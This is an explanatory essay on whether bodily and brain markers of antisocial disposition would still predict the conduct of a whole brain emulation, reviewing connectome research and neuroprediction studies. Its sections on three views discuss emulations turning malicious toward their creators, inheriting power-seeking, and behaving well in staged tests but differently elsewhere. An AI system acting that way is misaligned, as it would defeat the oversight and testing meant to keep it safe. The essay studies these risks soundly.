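# Whether biological markers of antisocial disposition remain valid in an emulated mind

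## What the markers measure and what an emulation would be

Some measurements of the living body, such as a slow resting heart rate, correlate with violence, rule-breaking or callousness. A whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) would be a computer model that reproduces the parts and causal dynamics of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The technology does not yet exist. Because an emulated person might hold a good deal of power, some writers propose using these bodily measurements to screen candidates before emulation.

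Suppose a forty-year-old woman applies to be emulated. Her brain scan, heart rate, stress hormones and sweat response to a warning tone all fall in the ordinary range, so the screeners pass her. A laboratory then scans her brain in full detail, and the emulation runs for ten years. It has no heart. It thinks a hundred times faster than its employers, exists in several hundred copies, and can gain or lose things that no human has ever had at stake. None of the people whose data went into the tests lived like that. The question is whether her results still help predict what the emulation will do.

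### Markers, dispositions and validity

A biological marker is a bodily or neural measurement that researchers use to predict a trait or conduct. The trait here is an antisocial disposition, a lasting tendency to harm others or break rules for one's own ends. A disposition shows only in some circumstances. A bookkeeper who would steal if the audits stopped has the disposition even while they continue, though she behaves like an honest colleague. Researchers therefore cannot observe a disposition directly and have to infer it from conduct, or from a rating based partly on conduct. The most important rating in this literature is for psychopathy, a cluster of traits including callousness, manipulation, impulsivity and rule-breaking. Assessors usually score it in offenders with the PCL-R, a checklist they complete from an interview and official records.

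Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts a stated outcome in a stated population and setting. It is commonly expressed as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Heart rate correlates negatively with antisocial behaviour, meaning that people with lower rates tend to show more of it. Predictive validity can also be expressed as the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a predictor ranks a random person who offends above a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

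For example, seven people leave prison, each with a risk score from some marker. Three of them, with scores of 9, 6 and 4, offend again. The other four, with scores of 7, 5, 3 and 2, do not. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The 9 is higher than all four of the non-reoffenders' scores, the 6 is higher than three of them, and the 4 is higher than two. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore correctly ordered, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

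The AUC measures only ranking. Accepting or refusing applicants also requires a cut-off. In this example, a cut-off of 6 would catch two of the three offenders and wrongly stop one of the four others. *Using the biopsychosocial model for identifying subgroups of detained juveniles* points out that there are no agreed cut-offs for biological markers, so someone had to judge what counted as the "ordinary range" in which the applicant's results fell.

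A marker's validity figure is specific to an outcome, a population and a setting. For example, in *Low resting heart rate, sensation seeking and the course of antisocial behaviour*, Hammerton, Heron and colleagues (2018) recorded resting heart rate at age 12 (the marker) and antisocial behaviour from 15 to 21 (the outcome). The participants were members of a British birth cohort (the population) growing up in ordinary homes, schools and first jobs (the setting).

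A study's result may change with the outcome it measures. *Reduced Cortisol in Boys with Early-Onset Conduct Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits* found that low cortisol, a stress hormone, was linked to callous and unemotional traits among boys with conduct disorder, but not that it marked out boys with conduct disorder in general. The population matters too, although its effect is often hard to isolate. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of research on planned aggression, describes work in which more aggressive adolescent boys had smaller heart-rate reactions, and a study of detained boys that found no such association. The second study also measured aggression with a laboratory task instead of a questionnaire, so either change could explain the discrepancy.

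The setting is the easiest of the four to forget, because parts of it never vary in this research. Every participant had a body, lived at the same speed as everyone else and existed only once. Applying a predictive relation to a population or setting other than the one where researchers found it is called transport. The usual statistical safeguard, cross-validation, does not test whether the relation still holds there. In cross-validation, the analyst fits a model on one part of a data set and checks it on another. Tortora, Meynen and colleagues (2020) describe this method in *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* and warn that small samples can make the resulting accuracy look too good. But even in a large sample, both parts usually come from the same kind of people in the same kind of setting.

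The table sets out the main families of markers.

| Marker family | What the instrument records | Outcomes researchers have compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | Heartbeats per minute at rest | Childhood conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, adult violence |
| Skin conductance and fear conditioning | How well the skin conducts a small current, which rises with sweating; in fear conditioning, the response to a signal that has come before something unpleasant | Psychopathy scores; criminal offending 20 years after a test at age 3 |
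| Brain structure | Size and tissue properties of brain regions on a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan | Psychopathy scores, including the PCL-R |
| Brain activity during tasks | Changes in blood oxygen in a brain region while the person does a task in the scanner | Rearrest |
| Electrical brain responses | Voltage at the scalp just after a stimulus or an action | Completion of drug treatment by prison inmates |
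| Gene variants | DNA sequence at chosen points, from blood or saliva | Childhood conduct problems, conviction for violence |
| Hormones | Cortisol and testosterone, usually in saliva | Conduct disorder, callous-unemotional traits, aggression |

The first two families reflect the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch rouses the body under stress, and its parasympathetic branch calms it. Skin conductance rises with sympathetic activity. Heart rate responds to both branches, so it does not isolate the activity of either, as *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* explains. Heart rate is the most studied of the physiological markers, according to *Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour*. *Born this way?*, a review of research on the origins of psychopathy, cites one meta-analysis that tied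 low skin conductance to psychopathy and another that tied low resting heart rate to antisocial behaviour more broadly.

The brain measures are newer. Tortora and colleagues use "neuroprediction" to mean forecasting behaviour or treatment outcome from brain structure or activity. In the study they treat as a first step, offenders performed a go/no-go task, which requires responding to one signal and holding back at another. The researchers looked at the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with impulse control and error processing, and then tracked who was rearrested. In a later study, researchers estimated the age of each offender's brain from neural measures, reasoning that youth is a major risk factor and that brains age at different rates. A third study, of forensic psychiatric patients, added resting blood flow in eight brain regions to conventional risk factors.

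Rearrest is a difficult outcome to apply to an emulation. It depends on what the police notice as well as on what the person does, and an emulation's world may have no equivalent of arrest.

### What would count as an emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must match them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The same difference applies to conduct. A model that only fits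 how a person behaves in familiar circumstances gives little assurance about behaviour in unfamiliar ones, where the applicant's emulation will spend ten years.

Building an emulation requires recordings of activity in living brains, a map of the structure of a dead brain, and a computer model that combines the two. The mapping destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. With methods like these, any test that needs the living body, such as a heart-rate reading, has to come before the scan.

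A connectome shows where the connections are. To make the neurons do anything, a modeller needs equations for them. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is among the simplest:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is the voltage it returns to without input, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops to a reset value. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of one neuron's activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. It reproduces the shape of real spikes but needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments so that the voltage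 can differ along its branches. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation requires, and only experiments can settle the question.

An emulation also needs equations for how synapses, the junctions between neurons, change. Heavy use temporarily weakens or strengthens a synapse over milliseconds to seconds. Other changes last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think these underlie learning and memory. A widely used rule for these longer changes is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. The basic rule misses effects that depend on how often neurons fire or on bursts of spikes, so modellers have developed versions that account for several spikes at once or track the calcium entering the cell. It is difficult to find out which rule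 describes a real synapse, because the changes unfold slowly and involve molecular processes that are hard to observe in living tissue. An error in the rule could change the emulation over the years until it was no longer the same person.

The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, gives a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include different cell types, use neurons at least as detailed as single points, and run at the timescale of spikes. The standard does not require learning, so a model could meet it and still be unable to acquire a habit, a grudge or a new way of cheating. That may be a sensible starting point for fly research, but it is too low for the applicant's case, since she would have changed over ten years and her emulation has to be able to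 change as well.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

Researchers published a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system in September 2026. It contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The tissue is the size of a poppy seed. Researchers cut it into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes running for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the fly map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling a brain of that size remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues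 could report at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked.

A wiring map can support a surprisingly good model of a few behaviours. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier map, of a female fly's brain, into a network of more than 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the map and fitted only one number, a scale factor for all synapses, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report these figures and note that the model leaves out spontaneous activity, direct electrical connections between neurons, and almost all of the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond.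 Nothing in such a model would correspond to the hormone row of the table above.

Eon Systems, a startup in which Shiu holds equity, connected this brain model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes that claim. The brain model ran in steps of 15 milliseconds. After each step, the software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Existing controllers for walking and grooming then generated the body's movements. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

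The September map prompted many similar projects, which connected fly connectomes to Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) says bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those synapses or the neurons' electrical properties, so modellers have to guess, borrow or fit these values. Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player was fitted to one track and made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could perform the task whatever the wiring was.

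Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that the causes inside a model are the right ones. Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd combination. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of a model based on a worm's connectome into walking commands for a simulated fly. The fly walked plausibly, even though worms have no legs. Similarly, if a laboratory talked to the applicant's emulation for an afternoon and found it just like her, that would be weak evidence that the same causes produced its behaviour.

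Most of these models cannot learn. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. No existing model has all of these, and the 2024 fly model did not learn. Gizmodo (2026) describes a Doom project that attempts a form of reinforcement by stimulating two dopamine cells when the player takes damage. More substantially, Januszewski and Jain report on a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome with other information to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers only one circuit in the hindbrain.

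Work at human scale is cruder. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports a plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it, and notes doubts about its feasibility.

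Schons guesses that a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. It would probably be generic, because researchers would have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would have no single original whose test results could carry over to it. The question of screening candidates arises only once a laboratory can reproduce one particular person.

### Four changes

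If that stage comes, the emulation's life would differ from the lives in which researchers validated the markers in four main ways:

- **No biological body.** The emulation would have no heart, skin or glands unless somebody modelled them, and its brain would lose the signals that these organs used to send.
- **Another speed.** Its subjective time, as counted by its own neural processes, could run much faster or slower than clock time outside.
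- **Copying.** Operators could save the emulation, restore it and run it many times over, so that one person's disposition would be at work in many places at once.
- **New incentives.** Different things would tempt and frighten it, since threats such as deletion and opportunities such as copying itself have no close equivalent in the lives of the people who took the tests.

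## Three views: the markers carry over, they fail, or they become unnecessary

Once the applicant's emulation is running, her resting heart rate describes a body that no longer exists. Whether it is still informative depends on how much of her the four changes leave intact. Writers on emulation have taken three positions that bear on this. Some expect an emulation to keep the original's character, in which case the markers should stay informative. Others expect its strange circumstances to bring out behavior that nobody could have predicted from the original. Still others think that operators could inspect or test the emulation itself, which would make the markers unnecessary. Most of these writers discuss how far people could trust an emulation rather than any particular measurement, so the claims about markers in the arguments below are inferences from their positions.

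### The markers carry over

The case for carrying over has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An emulation reproduces the causal organisation of the original's brain.
2. That organisation determines what the original is disposed to do in any given circumstances, including what harm she is disposed to do.
3. A marker measured in the original indicates part of that disposition.
4. So the marker indicates the same part of the emulation's disposition, and helps to predict what the emulation will do.

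Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, hold the first two premises in a strong form. They assume a copy so detailed that nobody could distinguish it from the original brain, and infer that it would start out with the original's memories, personality and values. They therefore think the choice of the first person to upload matters enormously, and liken it to deciding what sort of god to have. They would exclude anyone whose behaviour is far from normal, especially in destructive ways, and look for someone who dislikes conflict, cares about the welfare of strangers as well as friends, and has little interest in power. They suggest getting to know the candidates during a training period like the one NASA gave its astronauts. Such a search makes sense only if these traits survive the upload. But they also think it highly probable that an immortal emulation will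 at some point turn malicious towards its creators, and if they are right, careful selection achieves rather little.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a better-known version of the argument in 2014. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), he gave three reasons for thinking that detailed brain simulation is a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives: people and emulations should be able to understand each other, emulations should have motives and values similar to human ones because they derive from humans, and the work would need so much scanning equipment that people could see it coming. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. In particular, they warn that an emulation might also inherit aggression and power-seeking, and that people may be unable to reason about a mind that runs much faster than theirs.

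The warning about aggression is consistent with the view that markers carry over, since if an emulation can inherit aggression, there is good reason to look for it in the candidate. A more serious difficulty for this view is that Bostrom's argument compares emulations with other kinds of AI, which requires only that emulations have broadly human motives. Screening also requires the differences between individuals to survive. Emulation could preserve fear of loss, desire for approval and affection for children in everyone, yet blur whatever distinguishes a callous person from a kind one.

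Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose screening much like the applicant's. They worry about people with very high levels of at least some of four traits: psychopathy, sadism (pleasure in others' suffering), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality). They note that these traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. The first emulations would probably have great power to shape what followed, so it could be disastrous if one were derived from such a person. Screening the candidates would therefore be an unprecedented opportunity to reduce such people's influence.

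Most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie. Former colleagues could rate her instead, but she may have charmed or bribed them. *What is malevolence?*, a later post on the same concern, adds that people with high levels of these traits tend to conceal them, and that some report having fooled even their therapists. It also notes that the traits lie on a continuum, so any line between "psychopaths" and everyone else is fairly arbitrary. Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures that a candidate cannot easily manipulate, and suggest that electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) or scans of brain activity (fMRI) might eventually provide them. A scan might show that a candidate feels pleasure, or no distress, while watching somebody in pain. They say that this would probably take substantial scientific progress and that they have not looked into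 it in detail.

A measure that nobody can fake may still lose its validity after emulation. The applicant could hardly have falsified the size of her amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotions, but its size may not predict anything about her emulation.

Althaus and Baumann add two caveats. The first is that researchers might develop a brain test on an unrepresentative group. They need examples of people who have the traits, and would most obviously use people with a diagnosis. But people usually receive a diagnosis because their behaviour has caused them severe problems or because a crime has forced them into treatment, and a callous person with good self-control may avoid both. Althaus and Baumann illustrate this with the PCL-R, which has one group of items covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and another covering impulsivity, reactive anger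 and lack of realistic goals. They think that somebody who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than somebody who scores high on both. A test developed on prisoners could easily end up measuring impulsivity, and would then pass the callous but self-controlled candidate whom the screeners most want to stop.

Their other caveat is that competitive pressures, among other things, may change the population of emulations over time, so that later ones might be malevolent even if none of the first ones were. This limits how long screening would help, even if it worked perfectly.

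The premise that a marker indicates the disposition is the most open to doubt of the three. The claim about causal organisation is true almost by definition. But researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they have compared markers with outcomes such as rearrest. A marker that predicts rearrest might indicate readiness to hurt others, but it might equally indicate carelessness about the police, in which case it would be of little use for judging an emulation.

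### The markers fail

People who doubt the markers usually begin with the setting:

1. Conduct depends on a person and a setting together.
2. Emulation changes the setting drastically, and may change the person as well.
3. Researchers have established the relation between markers and conduct only in living people in human settings.
4. The relation does not survive changes as large as these.
5. So the markers do not predict an emulation's conduct.

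*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) covers a dispute over the first two premises. Eth proposes that whole brain emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. The review also gives an objection, which it traces to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an emulated brain may be less moral than its biological original because its environment and abilities will be rather different.

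Bostrom appears on both sides without contradicting himself, because a person's motives can stay the same while her conduct gets worse. A woman who has never been able to read her rivals' letters has never had to resist the temptation, so nobody, including her, knows whether she would. An emulation would gain many such abilities at once.

The review also reports Jilk and colleagues' reply that it will probably be hard to prove anything about the behaviour of any kind of AGI. That may be a fair answer to someone who prefers a different kind of AI, but it doesn't help screeners choose between two candidates for emulation, because it doesn't address the worry about changed conduct.

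*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo whose writer discloses extensive use of the AI model Claude, says it is far from obvious that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would encounter. The memo makes this remark in passing and gives no evidence for it, although it is hard to see what direct evidence anyone could offer yet.

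The memo's writer thinks the rules by which neurons fire are robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but that the rules of long-term change are delicate. Some antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last. The writer infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules of change would resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same but with altered learning, emotional control and personality. At worst, the uploaded person might be "effectively drunk or insane".

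Defenders of the markers can answer that such a botched copy is not an emulation, so their claim does not cover it. They are right by definition, but screeners might not know which they had, because a botched copy could seem normal in its first week. Still, the evidence here comes from drugs acting on living brains. It shows that small chemical changes can affect character, but not how large the errors in an actual emulation would be.

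Mineault and colleagues mention identical twins, who share their genes but can lead very different lives, as a reminder that a replica may behave in unintended ways when it receives different inputs. The comparison is loose because twins start with the same genome, whereas the applicant's emulation would start with her adult brain, already shaped by forty years of life. At first, it should resemble her much more than one twin resembles the other.

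All of this could be true and the markers could still be useful. The fourth premise, that the relation between marker and conduct does not survive, needs the most support. The objections above give reasons to expect emulations to behave worse than their originals, or at least differently, but screening depends on whether the candidates who looked riskier beforehand are still the riskier ones afterwards. A quick-tempered man who joins a submarine crew enters a very strange setting, but he may well still be more quick-tempered than the rest of the crew.

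Suppose that 2% of living people with a low score on some marker commit a serious offence within a certain period, compared with 6% of those with a high score, and that the rates among emulations are 20% and 60%. Offending would be ten times as common among emulations, but the marker would still distinguish safer candidates from more dangerous ones. Screeners would need to reconsider their cut-off, because those who had meant to accept a 2% risk would be accepting a 20% one. If the rate among emulations were instead 30% in both groups, the marker would be worthless. Knowing only that emulations live in unusual circumstances doesn't tell us which result to expect.

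### The markers become unnecessary

A person's motives are hidden from everyone else, which is why anybody bothers with her heart rate. An emulation would be software, and its operators could have full state access to it, meaning the ability to read every modelled variable at any moment, and to save, restore and alter the emulation. This suggests a different argument:

1. The operators of an emulation have full state access.
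2. With full state access they can read its motives directly, or place a copy in a situation and watch what it does.
3. Either method predicts conduct better than a measurement of the original could.
4. So once the emulation exists, nobody needs the markers.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Every copy made from one saved version begins with that version's motives, loyalties and dispositions. Operators could therefore put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, observe their software directly, and apply what they learned to fresh copies of the same version. Because copies' values might change as their experiences differed, Shulman proposes that members agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their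 values had moved far, and replaced with new copies.

Karnofsky says in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that copies would also allow unusually well-controlled experiments. Today, testing whether meditation helps people requires either comparing meditators with non-meditators, who differ from them in many other ways, or running a large and expensive randomised trial. A digital person could make a copy, have the copy meditate for several years, and compare the two. Digital people could also measure their own prejudices by having copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or sex. Karnofsky adds that others might come to expect such data from them.

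The same method could expose an antisocial disposition. Operators could make two emulated copies of the bookkeeper from the earlier example, then continue the audits for one and stop them for the other. This would test the disposition far more directly than a brain scan. However, Karnofsky assumes for most of the essay that digital people are just like us except that they can copy themselves, run at different speeds and live in virtual surroundings. This assumption is reasonable for exploring the technology's consequences, but in making it he takes for granted much of what skeptics of the markers dispute.

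Full state access also comes too late to inform the decision whether to scan. Because the scan destroys the brain, screeners who wait to test the emulation will get their answer after the applicant is dead. If the result is bad, they will have an emulation they dare not run and no living person to return to. They can therefore base the decision only on measurements of the original. Despite this confidence in testing, Shulman also recommends selecting the early emulations carefully, and observes in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane.

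Tests on copies might also be expensive. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* roughly estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to about five times human speed. (The hundredfold speed imagined for the applicant would need quite different hardware.) At five times human speed and the central figure of $40,000 an hour, a test lasting five subjective hours would cost about $40,000, which a laboratory could afford. Watching a copy live through ten subjective years would take two years and cost about $700 million. Measuring a resting heart rate costs almost nothing, so it can be worth doing even if it is a weak predictor.

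The weakest point, though, is the claim that operators could read motives directly. They could read every variable without knowing what it means. A human brain has something like 170 trillion synapses, and a complete record of their strengths would contain the applicant's grudges but no index for finding them. The memo's writer argues that people have much greater visibility into the internal states of language models, and will have invested far more effort in designing, aligning and testing them. The claim about visibility is more plausible if it means understanding, because researchers have worked on the internals of language models for years and have never had an emulated human brain to practise on. Taken literally, it seems wrong, since the operators of an emulation could read its variables just as completely. The difficulty may also grow with time. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*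 (2025) points out that an emulation in training could spend much of that time in brain states outside the normal human range and possibly beyond the reach of neuroscience.

### Which views can be true together

The view that markers carry over and the view that they fail conflict only if they concern the same marker, outcome and period. Heart rate could lose its predictive value while some measure of brain structure kept it. A marker could also predict behaviour well in an emulation's first week and hardly at all in its tenth year. Feygin and colleagues allow for this, since they expect an emulation to begin as a replica and then change with its own experiences. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that successful emulations should start with the same values as biological humans. In her view, whether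 those values then drift would depend on the environment, which people can shape and which determines what kinds of emulation flourish in the long run.

Markers could also carry over and later become unnecessary. Screeners might use them to decide whom to scan, then rely on tests of the copies. Shulman combines selection and testing in much the same way.

The view that the markers fail is harder to reconcile with the view that they become unnecessary. If the markers fail, screeners need a replacement, and full state access is the natural candidate. But the argument against the markers also casts doubt on the tests on copies. If conduct depends so heavily on the setting, good behaviour in a staged setting is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and the applicant's emulation will spend ten years in settings that nobody staged. Anyone who trusts such tests has to assume, as defenders of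 the markers do, that some dispositions hold steady across settings.

It is also possible that the markers fail and nobody can interpret the emulation's internals. The 2026 memo's position is close to this. Screeners would then have little evidence beyond the candidate's record and whatever behaviour they had the resources to observe.

Five questions divide the three views:

1. How well do the markers predict conduct in living people? If the relation is weak to begin with, there is little to carry over, however faithful the emulation.
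2. What happens to the relation when the mind has no biological body and runs at another speed? Part of the answer turns on whether a marker is a causal marker, which measures part of the process that produces the conduct, or a proxy marker, which accompanies the causes without being one of them.
3. Would the markers pick out people who do wrong under an emulation's incentives? Its opportunities may reward patience and planning, so white-collar offenders could be a better comparison than the violent offenders in many of the studies.
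4. How long does an emulation stay like its original, and how much can tests on copies reveal about conduct outside the tests?
5. Would full state access to a brain yield better predictors than the markers? The nearest evidence comes from artificial neural networks, to which researchers already have complete access and which they have searched for signs of deception and other bad conduct.

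## How well the markers predict conduct in living people

The best-known attempts to predict offending from brain scans used rearrest as the outcome. They are more relevant to the applicant's case than heart rate is, because a scan at least measures the organ that an emulation would reproduce.

### Responses to error, and rearrest

Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013, *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*) scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. During the scan, the men did the go/no-go task mentioned earlier, pressing a button when they saw an X and holding back when they saw a K. Because X appeared on 84% of trials, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks. The researchers measured how strongly the anterior cingulate cortex responded to these mistakes, compared with correct presses. They had chosen the exact spot in advance,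 using scans of 102 non-offenders. The theory is that a man whose cingulate responds weakly learns less from his mistakes.

The follow-up averaged just under three years. Men with low activity had about twice the odds of rearrest after adjustment for age, PCL-R scores, drug and alcohol problems, and errors on the task.

The doubled odds reflect a modest difference in rearrest rates. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, Poldrack (2013) reports that 60% of the men in the half with lower brain activity were rearrested, compared with 46% in the other half, or roughly 29 men and 22 men. A screener who failed everyone in the lower half would have stopped 29 of the 51 men who were rearrested, and also 19 of the 45 who were not. This crude split gives an AUC of about 0.57, though a finer use of the scores might do somewhat better.

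There is also the matter of how the researchers checked the model. Aharoni and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the same 96 men and refitting the model each time. This can show that a result does not hang on a few unusual men, but it does not measure how well the model predicts anyone else. Poldrack and the statistician Jeanette Mumford therefore took the published data and cross-validated the model, holding back a tenth of the men at a time. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none):

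Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A forecast of 60% for a man who is later arrested adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the sum, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Over 48 months, a model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity lowered the score to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. So the scan improved forecasts for men outside the fitted group, but it reduced the error by only about 3%.

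The study was also less useful for screening because only nine of the men had a new arrest for violence, too few to analyze separately. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain markers alone could ever outperform existing risk tools, and hoped at most that the markers would add some predictive value.

### The 78% model

*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) reports a more impressive result from 45 of the same 96 men, who had also done the task while electrodes recorded voltages at the scalp. One of these voltages, the error positivity, peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after a mistake. The best model combined it with cingulate activity and classified 78% of the men correctly, including 83% of those with a new arrest and 71% of those without. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) still cites the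 78%, after putting the accuracy of current risk tools at 65–75%, which makes the brain measures look more accurate.

Steele and colleagues used a stricter check. For each man, they tuned the model's settings on the other men (leaving each of those out in turn) and only then classified him, so his own outcome couldn't influence the settings used. But they ran eleven such models on different combinations of measures, with accuracies from 61% to 78%, and the headline figure comes from the best one. The procedure doesn't correct for choosing the best model afterwards.

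The sample is also very small. The percentages work out to 32 correct classifications in 41 men, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 63% to 88%. That range does not account for the choice among models. The best logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, had an AUC of 0.658. Cingulate activity alone did not significantly predict rearrest in these 45 men.

This is also not an independent confirmation of the 2013 result, since the men were the same. Other encouraging findings have the same limitation. *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (Allen, 2021) improved on the original model by adding regions chosen from scans of 442 other inmates, and also found that connections between brain regions at rest helped predict rearrest. Both tests used men from the original sample, so a chance peculiarity of those men could recur across papers and look like agreement.

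### Trying the marker on new people

Allen's dissertation also reports the missing test, which applied the original measure, with the same task and brain location, to 290 new men and 248 women from the same research programme. Among the men, cingulate activity did not predict rearrest within four years, either for felonies overall or for non-violent and violent felonies separately. Over a longer follow-up, it was marginally associated with violence. Age at release and PCL-R scores did help predict felony rearrest in the same analysis, so the outcome was at least partly predictable.

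Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, followed the 248 women for nearly seven years on average. Cingulate activity predicted non-violent felony rearrest in the opposite direction from the men's results, with each additional unit of activity associated with a rearrest rate about 40% higher. Adding the scan to age and PCL-R scores raised the AUC from 0.683 to 0.701.

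Allen and colleagues present this as support for the region's usefulness, and in a loose sense it is. Screening, though, depends on the direction of the relationship. Applying the 2013 study's rule to these women would have tended to pass the riskier ones and stop the safer ones. The two groups came from the same state's prisons, did the same task and had the same kind of scan, and an emulation would differ from both far more than they differ from each other.

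Until we know why the sign changed, nobody can say which sign to expect in an emulation. Allen and colleagues considered anxiety, which is more common in women, as an explanation, but activity was unrelated to anxiety scores in their sample. Traits of borderline personality disorder were associated with higher activity but could not explain the result alone.

Allen and colleagues also mention that a study of 127 young men failed to replicate the cingulate result. They suggest that the participants' age might explain this, since younger people show less of this error-related activity. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* reports that, in the same study, including biological measures raised the models' predictive accuracy from 68–75% to 72–80%. These percentages describe how well the models ranked people, as an AUC does, so they are not comparable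 with the 78% of men whom Steele and colleagues classified correctly.

Early results for brain age are more promising. *Age of gray matters* describes a model trained to estimate age from the brain scans of 1,332 imprisoned men, then tested on 93 other offenders with known outcomes. Estimates based on certain frontal and temporal regions predicted reoffending better than the men's actual ages did, even though age is already a strong predictor. Allen cites American figures in which 67.6% of offenders released at 21 or younger were arrested again within eight years, compared with 13.4% of those released at 65 or older. But 93 people is again a small sample, and the cingulate result also looked good at that stage.

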